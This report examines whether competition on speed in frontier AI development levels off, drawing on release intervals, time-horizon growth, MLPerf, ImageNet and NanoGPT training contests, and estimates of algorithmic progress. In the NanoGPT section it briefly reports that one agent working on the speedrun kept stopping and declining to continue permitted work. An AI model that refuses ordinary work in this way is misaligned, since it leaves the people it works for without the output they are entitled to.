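# Whether competition on speed in AI development tends to plateau

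## What speed, racing and plateau mean here

A small group of companies builds the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. They compete on quality and price, but each also tries to train its next model, release it and get it into use before the others do. This competition on speed may level off, give way to competition on something else, or keep intensifying. Which of these is happening depends a good deal on what one measures, because "speed" in AI development covers several quantities that may not rise and fall together.

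In this report, a frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached at the time. A company's flagship is the most capable model it offers.

### From raw data to paying customers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes development as a series of overlapping stages. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. They then pretrain the model, which teaches it to predict that data. Pretraining is usually the longest stage. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A training run is one continuous process of fitting a model on a cluster of chips, and "compute" is the computing power it uses.

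The model that comes out of pretraining holds a lot of information but makes a poor product. Developers refine it in post-training, partly by training it on good examples and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to good answers. They alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. They then build a system around the model that people can use, with features such as a chat window, web access and filters against harmful requests.

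A company can use a finished model internally, for its own research and programming, or sell access to it through an app or an interface that other firms build on. Outsiders know little about the internal use. Selling access has a running cost because every answer uses chip time, and models that reason step by step before answering use more. After release, companies keep improving a model by fine-tuning it further, without repeating the pretraining. This is partly why a company whose pretraining runs last months can still release new models weeks apart.

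After training a model, a company still has a lot of work to do before releasing it to the public, and this takes effort away from building the next model. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) lists some of this work: filters for dangerous requests, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud partners, legal review, and extra training for things that customers want but the company's own researchers don't, such as slide decks.

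### Four measures of speed

The narrowest measure of speed is the time needed to train a fixed model. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, an industry benchmark, measures the wall-clock time a computer system takes to train a given model on given data to a set quality. In June 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA reported a benchmark time of 7.07 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, on 8,192 chips. Real pretraining takes weeks or months, partly because developers of frontier models change the size of the task. A company whose hardware becomes twice as fast can finish in half the time or train a bigger model without finishing sooner.

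The release interval is the number of days between one model release and the next, for one company or for the whole industry. It depends on which releases are counted. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on September 28, 2026 and Claude Haiku 5.5 nine days later, on October 7, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. The two models belong to different product lines, so this interval doesn't show that a new generation arrives every nine days.

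Capability gain is the rate at which the best models improve. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California, publishes these estimates, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists several. GPT-4, released in March 2023, managed tasks of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, managed tasks of about 3 hours. The time horizon therefore grew by a factor of about 45 in 29 months, or about five and a half doublings. Because the growth is multiplicative, it makes sense to express its speed as a doubling time.

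The last term is the release lag, the time from a finished model to its wide use. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI competition, models rival firms whose internal progress becomes visible to each other, and starts to earn money, only after this lag.

An invented company shows how far these measures can come apart.

| Measure | Year one | Year two | Change in speed |
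|---|---|---|---|
| Time to train a fixed model | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | Faster |
| Release interval | 90 days | 120 days | Slower |
| Doubling time of the time horizon, best internal model | 12 months | 6 months | Faster |
| Release lag | 30 days | 120 days | Slower |

A customer who watches only the release calendar would conclude that this company has slowed down, although its internal progress is now twice as fast. Faster progress and a longer release lag both widen the gap between internal and released models. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the best internal model exceeds a newly released one by a factor of 2 raised to the power (lag ÷ doubling time). In year one, the internal model is about 6 percent ahead. Had the lag stayed at 30 days in year two, the gap would still have doubled to about 12 percent because internal progress was faster. With the lag at 120 days, it reaches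 58 percent. Patel makes the same point about real companies, that an unchanged lag in days becomes a larger gap in capability as progress speeds up.

### What makes the competition a race

Competition is a race when finishing before a rival brings a reward of its own. Two airlines that cut their fares are competing but not racing, because once both have cut, it hardly matters which did so a week sooner. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes the benefit as coming from being first to "develop, deploy, or control" a technology, and a competitor can be first at one of these without being first at the others.

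AI developers compete for market share, the best talent and data, and the power to set industry standards, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). They also compete for investment. Each new capability can help justify the next funding round, data centre or stock listing, according to Reporter.gr's *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα*, a Greek article from September 2026 that drew on Reuters. National position is also at stake. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* quotes President Trump telling American companies that they must not slow down, because "whoever wins AI, wins".

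Competition for talent can reward care as well as speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), reports that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice after a few candidates told them this. But he also concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

Research advantage is the reward that has changed most in 2026, because the best model now helps build its successor. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and reported on November 5 that the company's benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that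 it had not released. This reward goes to whoever trains first, whether or not they release the model. Patel argues that a leading company stands to earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more of its current models. If companies reason this way, a lack of new releases is weak evidence that the race has eased.

Arriving first may not be as valuable as all this suggests. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that key decision-makers appear to believe it is, and that this belief is what matters for competition. International Business Times Australia also points out that no company has defined what winning would mean, and that a benchmark lead, a cheap model that businesses use and a large distribution network are different achievements. Formal race models, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026)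 traces back to 1979 work on patent races, have to specify a prize, although the prize in the real contest is vague.

### How a speed race ends or eases

A speed race can run into a physical limit, or an economic one, where going faster costs more than it returns. Firms can also shift their effort to another goal, such as price or reliability, because buyers now care more about it. Or they can choose to go slower than they are able to.

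Computer processors are a well-documented case of a limit followed by a shift. For decades chip makers competed on clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second. Intel passed 2 gigahertz (GHz), or two billion cycles a second, in August 2001. On the existing trend it should have reached 10 GHz by early 2005, but it had reached only 3.4 GHz. In *The Free Lunch Is Over*, the programmer Herb Sutter (2004) dated the flattening to early 2003, attributed it to heat, power consumption and leaking current, and concluded that the clock race was over, "at least for now". A chip's power use rises in proportion to its frequency and to the square of its voltage, so each extra gigahertz made the heat harder to remove. Intel had faster samples in its laboratory, but they needed impractical amounts of cooling, and in autumn 2004 the company abandoned its 4 GHz chip.

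Chip makers kept competing, and the number of transistors per chip kept growing. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put more cores, or processors, on each chip. Intel's Core 2 Duo of 2006 had two cores and ran at 2.93 GHz (*Spending Moore's Dividend*), a slower clock speed than that of the chips Sutter had described two years before, so anyone tracking clock speed alone would have recorded a decline. Two 3 GHz cores do less work than one 6 GHz core, because the cores must coordinate and most programs of the time could use only one. Those programs had doubled in speed every 18 to 20 months through the 1980s and 1990s. They kept getting faster after that, but *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) finds that their gains slowed considerably in the mid-2000s.

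In the current AI debate, "pacing" means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026) called for it in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, said explicitly that it does not mean halting training, and wrote, "Progress will still seem fast." Successful pacing might therefore appear on a chart only as a gentler slope.

When a company slows down, outsiders can easily confuse restraint with a change of goal. The journalist Reed Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. On that reading, a company that slows down is following its market. The difference should show when a rival speeds up. A company that now competes on price or reliability has little reason to respond, while one that is holding back still sees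 all the rewards of arriving first and now stands to lose them to the rival.

### Telling a plateau from a pause

A plateau means that a measure of speed stops rising while the firms still compete. For three of the measures, fewer minutes or days means higher speed. The table lists what would count as evidence for or against a plateau.

| Measure | For a plateau | Against a plateau |
|---|---|---|
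| Time to train a fixed model | The best time on an unchanged task stops falling over several rounds, although entrants bring newer or more chips | Records keep falling, even by smaller steps |
| Release interval | The number of days between comparable models holds steady for a year or more | The interval keeps shrinking when one compares flagship with flagship |
| Capability gain | The doubling time stops shortening, on tests with room left at the top | The doubling time keeps shortening |
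| Release lag | The number of days from finished training to general availability stops falling | The number of days keeps falling |

If a release interval or release lag grows longer, that kind of speed has dropped, which is a stronger finding than a plateau. A steady interval is a plateau only in how often releases come. In *MLPerf Benchmarks*, NVIDIA advertises an "annual rhythm" of new chips, and a company can keep to such a rhythm for years while each generation far outperforms the one before. Similarly, if a time horizon keeps doubling every six months, the speed of progress has plateaued while capability keeps rising fast.

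A false plateau is most likely in measures of capability. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that when METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, only five of its 228 tasks took a human 16 hours or longer. Once models pass nearly every task in a test, their scores bunch together whether or not progress has slowed. The same shortage of hard tasks can produce a false acceleration. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66, and Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent speed-up was real.

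The choice of models affects the measured pace of AI progress as much as the choice of test does. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) acknowledges that public models alone can support the argument that capability jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise improved at its old pace, but shows that this argument fails once Anthropic's internal models are included. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses OpenAI's own data on the everyday tasks its staff give to AI. It finds that the length of task completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. The data still show growth and cover only one company over a few months, but they are a reason not to judge the pace of progress by benchmarks alone.

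Even a real plateau takes time to recognize. When Sutter wrote in December 2004, clock speeds had been below their earlier trend for nearly two years, and by Sutter's account most people had only recently begun to notice.

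## Contests to train the same model in the least time

The simplest speed contests in AI fix the model, the data and the target quality, and rank entrants by training time. Entrants can't win by training a bigger model, so these contests show how training speed changes when people compete on speed alone. The best documented are the ImageNet contest of 2017 to 2020, the MLPerf Training benchmark, and a volunteer contest called the NanoGPT speedrun.

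### ImageNet in an hour, then in half a minute

The contest used a version of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. The model was ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training it took 29 hours on a single server with eight GPUs, the graphics chips that do most AI training. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, trained it in one hour at Facebook using 256 of the same chips.

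Other teams soon trained the model much faster. Five months later, *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* (Akiba and Suzuki, 2017) reported a time of 15 minutes. *Massively Distributed SGD* (Mikami, Suganuma and colleagues, 2018), from Sony, reported 122 seconds, and *Yet Another Accelerated SGD* (Yamazaki, Kasagi and colleagues, 2019), from Fujitsu, reported 74.7 seconds. *Exploring the limits of Concurrency in ML Training on Google TPUs* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2020) described the fastest run here, Google's, which took 28 seconds. Most of the figures below come from a comparison that Yamazaki and colleagues compiled. The P100, P40 and V100 are NVIDIA chips, and TPUs are Google's. Accuracy is the share of test images that the trained network labels correctly on its first guess.

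| Team | Published | Chips | Batch size | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 8 P100 | 256 | 29 hours | 75.3% |
| Facebook | June 2017 | 256 P100 | 8,192 | 1 hour | 76.3% |
| Google | 2017 | One full TPU pod | 8,192, later 16,384 | 30 minutes | 76.1% |
| Preferred Networks | November 2017 | 1,024 P100 | 32,768 | 15 minutes | 74.9% |
| Jia and colleagues | July 2018 | 2,048 P40 | 65,536 | 6.6 minutes | 75.8% |
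| Google | November 2018 | 1,024 TPU v3 | 65,536 | 1.8 minutes | 75.2% |
| Sony | November 2018 | 3,456 V100 | 55,296 | 2.0 minutes | 75.3% |
| Fujitsu | March 2019 | 2,048 V100 | 81,920 | 74.7 seconds | 75.1% |
| Google | November 2020 | 4,096 TPU v3 | 65,536 | 28 seconds | 75.9% (target) |

Between June 2017 and November 2018 the best time halved about every three and a half months. Over the next two years it halved about once a year, so improvement slowed in percentage terms too, well before the contest stopped. The times aren't strictly comparable, because some of the faster teams gave up about a percentage point of accuracy. Fujitsu's network reached the 74.9 percent that MLPerf required at the time, but not the 75.9 percent that Google had to reach in 2020.

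Facebook cut training time from 29 hours to one almost entirely by using more chips. With 32 times as many chips, training was 29 times faster. Google's 28-second run was about 129 times faster than Facebook's one-hour run but used only 16 times as many chips. Faster chips and better software must have supplied the remaining factor of eight.

### Why more chips stop helping

A network trains in steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of images and compute the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters to reduce errors. Each chip processes part of the batch, and the chips then average their gradients. A chip works efficiently only if its share is reasonably large, so using more chips means using a larger batch. But a larger batch means fewer steps for the same number of passes through the data. In 90 passes through ImageNet, a batch of 256 gives 450,000 steps, a batch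 of 8,192 gives about 14,000, and Fujitsu's batch of 81,920 gave 1,440.

Each step then has to achieve more, so Goyal and colleagues multiplied the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, by the same factor as the batch. They reasoned that 32 small steps in nearly the same direction add up to one step 32 times as long. This assumes that the gradient barely changes over those 32 steps, which is false early in training, when the network changes quickly. They therefore started with a low learning rate and raised it gradually over the first five passes through the data, a technique called warm-up.

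In their tests, the network mislabelled 23.6 percent of the test images when trained with a batch of 256. With a batch of 8,192 and the same learning rate, the error was 41.7 percent. Raising the learning rate reduced it to 24.8 percent, and adding the gradual warm-up reduced it to 23.7 percent. With batches larger than about 8,192, the error rose again despite both measures.

Later teams found ways to raise this limit on batch size. *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017) gave each layer of the network its own learning rate and reported a batch of about 32,000 with a drop of 0.7 percentage points in accuracy. Sony's team enlarged the batch during training. In 2019, Fujitsu's team found that batches above 81,920 fell short of the target of 74.9 percent accuracy. *Accelerating Large Batch Training via Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio (GSNR)* (2023) reported 74.82 percent with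 a batch of about 96,000, just below the same target, so the limit had hardly moved.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explain why there is a ceiling at all. The gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data, and adding examples averages out the noise. Once the noise is small compared with the gradient itself, further examples barely improve the estimate. The batch size at which this changeover happens is the critical batch size. If B is the batch size and C the critical batch size, their model gives:

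- steps needed = minimum possible steps × (1 + C/B)
- examples processed = minimum possible examples × (1 + B/C)

| Batch size as a multiple of the critical size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples processed, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 17 |

Suppose a team adds chips in proportion to the batch, so that each step takes the same time. Quadrupling the number of chips cuts training time by 60 percent when the batch grows from a quarter of the critical size to the critical size, but by only 15 percent when it grows from 4 times the critical size to 16 times.

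McCandlish and colleagues put the limit for ImageNet at tens of thousands of images, and Google's results are consistent with this. Kumar and colleagues needed 44 passes through the data with a batch of about 4,000 and 88 passes with a batch of about 64,000, which is twice as much computation for the same accuracy. With these figures, the formula gives a critical batch size of about 57,000. This estimate is rough because the two runs may have differed in other settings, but it suggests that the record entries had already reached the point where larger batches bring diminishing returns.

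The other limit on speed was communication between chips. The chips have to exchange gradients after every step, and in Google's tests this took almost the same time however many chips there were, while the computation per step kept shrinking. With 4,096 chips, the exchange took up 22 percent of each step. Google's previous entry, described in *Scale MLPerf-0.6 models on Google TPU-v3 Pods* (Kumar, Bittorf and colleagues, 2019), had used 1,024 chips of the same type. Four times as many chips, together with a year of software improvements, made training only 2.67 times faster. Sony's team measured speed per chip at 85 percent of the ideal with 1,024 chips and 73 percent with 4,096. Its run on 4,096 chips took 7 seconds longer than its run on 3,456, though the two runs used different schedules of batch sizes.

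By 2020 there was also little practical benefit in going faster. Google's 28-second run needed between two and eight minutes of preparation, depending on the software, which the benchmark didn't count. Saving another ten seconds would have made no difference to anyone who wanted a trained ResNet-50. Attention had moved to language models, where Kumar and colleagues saw a "space race" between laboratories building ever larger ones. ResNet-50 was no longer among the MLPerf Training models that NVIDIA listed in November 2025. The contest had reached a limit, but the loss of interest probably did more to end it.

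### MLPerf and the replaced tasks

A group of universities and companies founded MLPerf in 2018 and made this kind of contest a regular event, with shared rules and several models. Entrants report the number and type of chips they used, so readers can separate the sources of a gain in speed.

The best current example is DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model (one that anybody can download and run) with 671 billion parameters. MLCommons (2026) added it to version 6.0 of the benchmark in June 2026, and the best time in that round was 2.02 minutes. According to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, the best time fell 32 percent in November, to 1.38 minutes. Neither time covers a full training run, because entrants train the model only part of the way.

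| Source of the gain | Comparison | Time in minutes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 8,192 against 10,240 GB300 chips, November | 1.53 → 1.38 | 10% |
| Better chips | 1,024 GB300 against 1,024 Vera Rubin chips, November | 8.03 → 4.14 | 48% |
| Better software and tuning | 8,192 GB300 chips, June against November | 2.02 → 1.53 | 24% |

The large gain from better chips didn't contribute to the record, because nobody entered more than 1,024 of the new Vera Rubin chips. Most of the improvement since June therefore came from software. Hardwareluxx reports that software raised performance on unchanged hardware by about 20 percent for AMD and by 20 to 85 percent for NVIDIA, depending on the model. It partly credits AI coding agents that tune the programs running on the chips.

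Adding chips brought diminishing returns, as it did in the ImageNet contest. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0* lists June times for NVIDIA's older GB200 chips of 7.8 minutes with 2,048 chips, 4.8 with 4,096 and 3.3 with 8,192. (The article labels them as seconds, but NVIDIA's own table is in minutes.) With perfect scaling, each doubling would halve the time, but the first cut it by 38 percent and the second by 31. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Vera Rubin kept above 97 percent of ideal efficiency from 256 to 1,024 chips, but the losses on older chips were also small at that scale.

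Record times can overstate or understate progress if one ignores the number of chips. Between November 2025 and June 2026, NVIDIA's best time for Llama 3.1 405B fell from 10 minutes to 7.07, but the company used 60 percent more chips, so total chip time rose by 13 percent. Over the same period, its best time for FLUX.1, an image generator, rose from 12.5 minutes to 17.1. It used 512 chips instead of 1,152, and total chip time fell by 39 percent.

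Few of these tasks stay in the benchmark long enough to show a plateau. Llama 3.1 405B pretraining was the newest and most demanding test when Genkina reported on it in *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*, but it had dropped out of the suite by November 2026. MLCommons said it chose new tasks because most developers now use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only a fraction of the network for each piece of text. The November round also added a reinforcement-learning task and a new recommendation model. Replacing a task keeps the benchmark relevant, but comparisons then have to start over, so nobody finds out when training times on the old task would have stopped improving.

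One task, fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, got no faster between November 2025 and June 2026, taking 0.40 minutes on 512 chips of the same generation both times. One interval on unchanged hardware is too little evidence to call a plateau. In the next round, Vera Rubin delivered 1.5 times the performance per chip on the same task.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, which the researcher Keller Jordan runs, also fixes the hardware, so every gain has to come from better methods or software. Volunteers train a small language model with 124 million active parameters on eight NVIDIA H100 chips until its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, falls to 3.28. According to a copy of the contest's page on Ecosyste.ms, the starting time in May 2024 was 45 minutes. The same program had taken 90 minutes on eight older A100 chips.

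In June 2026 the record fell from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, according to a post collected by Backlist (2026). Contestants had cut the original time by 97 percent in two years. On average, the time halved about every five months, a decline of 13 to 14 percent a month.

The seconds saved had to shrink as runs got shorter, so percentages are a fairer measure. The June record cut the time by 3 percent. At the start of the contest, a 3 percent cut would have saved about 80 seconds, which is longer than the whole run now takes. But even in percentages, the pace seems to have dropped. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* covers a period in 2025 when the record fell by about 7 percent a month, half the two-year average, so the early months must have been much faster. These few data points can't establish the shape of the curve, but they fit a rapid start followed by a slower decline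 that hasn't yet levelled off.

The same post estimates how much time each of the 16 changes made in those three months saved. None saved more than about 4 seconds. Ten were changes to the model or the training method, which together saved about 19 seconds, and six were engineering improvements, which saved about 9. The most useful changes included varying how far back in the text the model looks, mixing batch sizes within one run, lining up the training text with the beginnings of documents, and using a faster routine for attention, the operation that relates each word to earlier ones. Progress of this kind slows when contributors run short of small ideas.

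AI agents may now be able to provide some of that supply. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned the contest's history into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent received the code for one record and had to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. Some agents also got hints, ranging from pseudocode to a description in the style of a research paper. Even with detailed hints, the models of mid-2025 struggled to reproduce improvements that people had already made. A year later, an AI system at the start-up Recursive set the 77.34-second record.

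In a year, agents went from failing to reproduce earlier results to setting a new record, which is a big change even though the record was a small improvement. Prime Intellect, a company, let agents work on the speedrun by themselves and published about 10,000 logs of their runs. It found that the agents were very good at searching through settings and combining known methods, but had trouble coming up with new ideas and needed fresh human records to keep improving. One model kept stopping and declining to continue, while another never stopped but could spend hours on the same few settings. If agents show the same strengths and weaknesses more widely, they will use up the available ideas faster, and progress in the contest could level off sooner unless people or better agents find new ones.

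### When the target moves

Developers of frontier models work under the same constraints but don't have to keep the task fixed. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2018 OpenAI estimate that the computing used to train leading models was doubling every 3.5 months. ImageNet training times were halving at almost exactly that pace in 2017 and 2018. If a laboratory had sped up its training at the ImageNet pace while the computing its models needed grew at the pace OpenAI estimated, its training runs would have stayed about the same length.

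McCandlish and colleagues found that the ceiling on batch size, which they call the critical batch size, rises during training as the model improves and tends to be higher for harder tasks. For agents playing the video game Dota 2, it was in the millions. A frontier developer can therefore use far more chips effectively than the ImageNet teams could. SpaceX's Colossus 2 system has 550,000 GB200 and GB300 chips, according to Hardwareluxx, more than 50 times as many as the largest MLPerf entry. But training any given model still takes a minimum number of sequential steps, however many chips are used.

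Cost also matters more at the frontier. A contestant can double the computation to save a few seconds, as Google did with its 88 passes. A developer that runs tens of thousands of chips for months would have to train a smaller model or run fewer experiments to do the same, so it has good reason to accept a run much slower than the fastest possible. The methods may also not work at larger scale. The NanoGPT speedrun is a small, clean example of algorithmic progress, in which better methods reach the same result with less computing, but its rules reward whatever gets one small model to a specific loss fastest. A change that saves two seconds there may do nothing for a model thousands of times larger.

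Reinforcement learning may be harder to speed up with more chips than pretraining. In the November 2026 MLPerf round, the new reinforcement-learning task gained much less from larger clusters than DeepSeek-V3 did, on both generations of NVIDIA chips. Batch size is unlikely to be the cause, because McCandlish and colleagues expected complex reinforcement learning to tolerate especially large batches. Hardwareluxx suspects limits in how far the work can be divided or in communication between chips. This was the task's first round, so entrants may still find ways around the problem.

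## Why training runs stop getting longer

For several years, training runs for frontier models grew longer as well as larger. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, GPT-3, released in 2020, trained for 15 days, and GPT-4, released in 2023, trained for 95. A longer run gets more compute out of the same chips. But a run that starts later can use better chips and better methods, so a developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date should not start as early as it can.

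### Finding the best starting date

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this trade-off into a short calculation. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline T. On the starting date S it buys its chips and settles its training method, and it keeps both until the end. "Effective compute" is the actual compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If the effective compute that the budget buys per day grows at a continuous rate g, then:

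- effective compute per day, for a run starting at S = e^(gS)
- time available = T − S
- total effective compute = e^(gS) × (T − S)

The total is largest when its derivative with respect to S, e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1], is zero, which happens when the run length T − S is 1/g. Delaying the start by a day makes each remaining day more productive by a fraction g, but leaves one day fewer. The gain and the loss are equal when the run lasts 1/g, however far away the deadline is.

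The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.46 years. With hardware progress alone, g is about 0.28 and the best run lasts about 3.5 years. Epoch AI later repeated the calculation with hardware improving by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3. That makes g 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40, and the best run lasts 8.6 months.

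The table applies these rates to a deadline two years away. The last column counts effective compute in months of training at today's level.

| Start | Length of run | Effective compute per day, relative to today | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 24 months | 1 | 24 |
| Month 6 | 18 months | 2.0 | 36 |
| Month 12 | 12 months | 4.1 | 49 |
| Month 15.4 | 8.6 months | 6.0 | 52 |
| Month 18 | 6 months | 8.2 | 49 |
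| Month 21 | 3 months | 11.6 | 35 |

Starting immediately gives less than half the best result. Results vary little near the best run length, though, and a run of 6 or 12 months comes within 7 percent of the best result.

If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, g rises to 2.60 and the best length for a training run falls to 4.6 months. Competition that speeds up research therefore gives developers a reason to train for less time.

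### How long runs have lasted

Epoch AI compared this limit with the training times of 38 language models published since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. Those times grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. On that trend, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent range from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit is also uncertain, with a range from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

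The largest models may have stopped following the trend well before that. Epoch AI's list of individual training times, which ends in July 2025, includes six models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

| Model | Published | Training time | Compute, relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 days | 1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 days | 2.4 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 104 days | 0.5 |
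| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 92 days | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 89 days | 1.8 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 days | 17 |

Training compute grew 17-fold in two years, while run length barely changed. Projecting the 1.4x trend in run length back from the crossover in May 2027 would put a typical run at about four months by the time of Grok 3.

Companies have published few run lengths in 2026. According to the blogger alby13 (2026), Elon Musk said that pretraining a 10-trillion-parameter model, the largest of seven then in training at SpaceX's Colossus 2, takes about two months. This is thin evidence, but it doesn't suggest that runs are approaching nine months.

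A plateau at three months is hard to explain by the 1/g rule alone. Under that rule, a 95-day run would be the best choice only if effective compute per dollar grew about 47-fold a year. Other disadvantages of long runs probably matter more. A developer earns nothing from a model still in training while rivals release theirs, and chips keep breaking. Sevilla and colleagues note that failures interrupted Meta's training of its OPT model every day or two.

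Some developers trained for longer, usually because they had fewer chips. The Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon-180B for 180 days with less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute, and released it six months after GPT-4.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Most of g comes from algorithmic progress, which researchers measure by how much less training compute a newer method needs to reach the same capability. If this year's method needs a third of last year's compute, algorithms have improved threefold. The term "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading, because the saving also includes the effect of better training data.

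One way to estimate the rate is to draw a line through models that reach the same benchmark score with less and less compute. With few models, the results can be absurd. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from February 2026, gives the example of GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-5 appeared about a month later, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the improvement over a year would be 244-million-fold.

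Other researchers fit a statistical model to many AI models at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts different benchmarks on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they weren't given the same tests. The usual weakness of this approach is that it assumes all companies have equally good methods at a given date, which is not true. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the start-up matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute, a gap larger than most estimates of a year's progress.

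Epoch AI's review puts the rate of algorithmic progress at about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher figure, based on the least compute that any model has needed to match an existing level of capability. That is the relevant rate for a company trying to catch up, but it probably overstates what a leader gains by waiting. A follower can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation, but the leader has no stronger model to copy.

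*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, also from February 2026, argues for a far lower rate. It estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer (the design that today's language models use), have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or roughly 30 percent a year. It suggests that higher figures may count some gains twice. For example, a company might buy more chips, lose efficiency because the chips have to communicate, and then recover it with better software. The company may record this as an algorithmic improvement, even though the larger cluster is only as efficient as the old one. The essay also warns against confusing gains in training with gains in running models. The threefold yearly gain in *The Price of Progress* (2025) concerns the cost of running models, so it doesn't belong in g.

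### Gains that come from scale

The dispute over the rate is partly about what causes the savings. By a widely used estimate, algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce this gain by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Together, the innovations they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the gains partly overlapped. The total stayed below 100 even when they included estimates from other research for innovations they hadn't tested.

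They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of language model, at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. When they extrapolated to the compute used in 2023, all the innovations together gave a 3,360-fold gain. The move to Transformers and a corrected rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data accounted for 88 percent of this gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is very long, since the largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters. But it could explain how efficiency appeared to improve every year while researchers found few large improvements, since developers were using more compute and so gained more from an old invention.

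This matters for the run-length rule, which assumes that better methods arrive with time. A developer gains nothing by waiting for an improvement it already has, even if that improvement will save more on next year's bigger cluster. Gundlach and colleagues show that measured efficiency gains depend heavily on the baseline. For a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows about 63 percent a year, while the advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. For a company deciding when to start a training run, the useful comparison is between the method it has now and the one it expects to have in a few months.

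Better data could account for much of the rest, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, tested this by combining model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At the largest scale tested, newer data improved efficiency by a factor of 12 and newer designs by a factor of 3.7. The combined improvement was a factor of only 1.57 per year. The models were small, and the experiment left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning, so the rate at the frontier is probably higher.

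The table shows what each rate implies for the longest worthwhile run, with hardware improving 1.35 times a year throughout.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Basis | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 21 months |
| 1.57x | Dwarkesh Podcast, small models | 16 months |
| 2x | Epoch AI, low end | 12 months |
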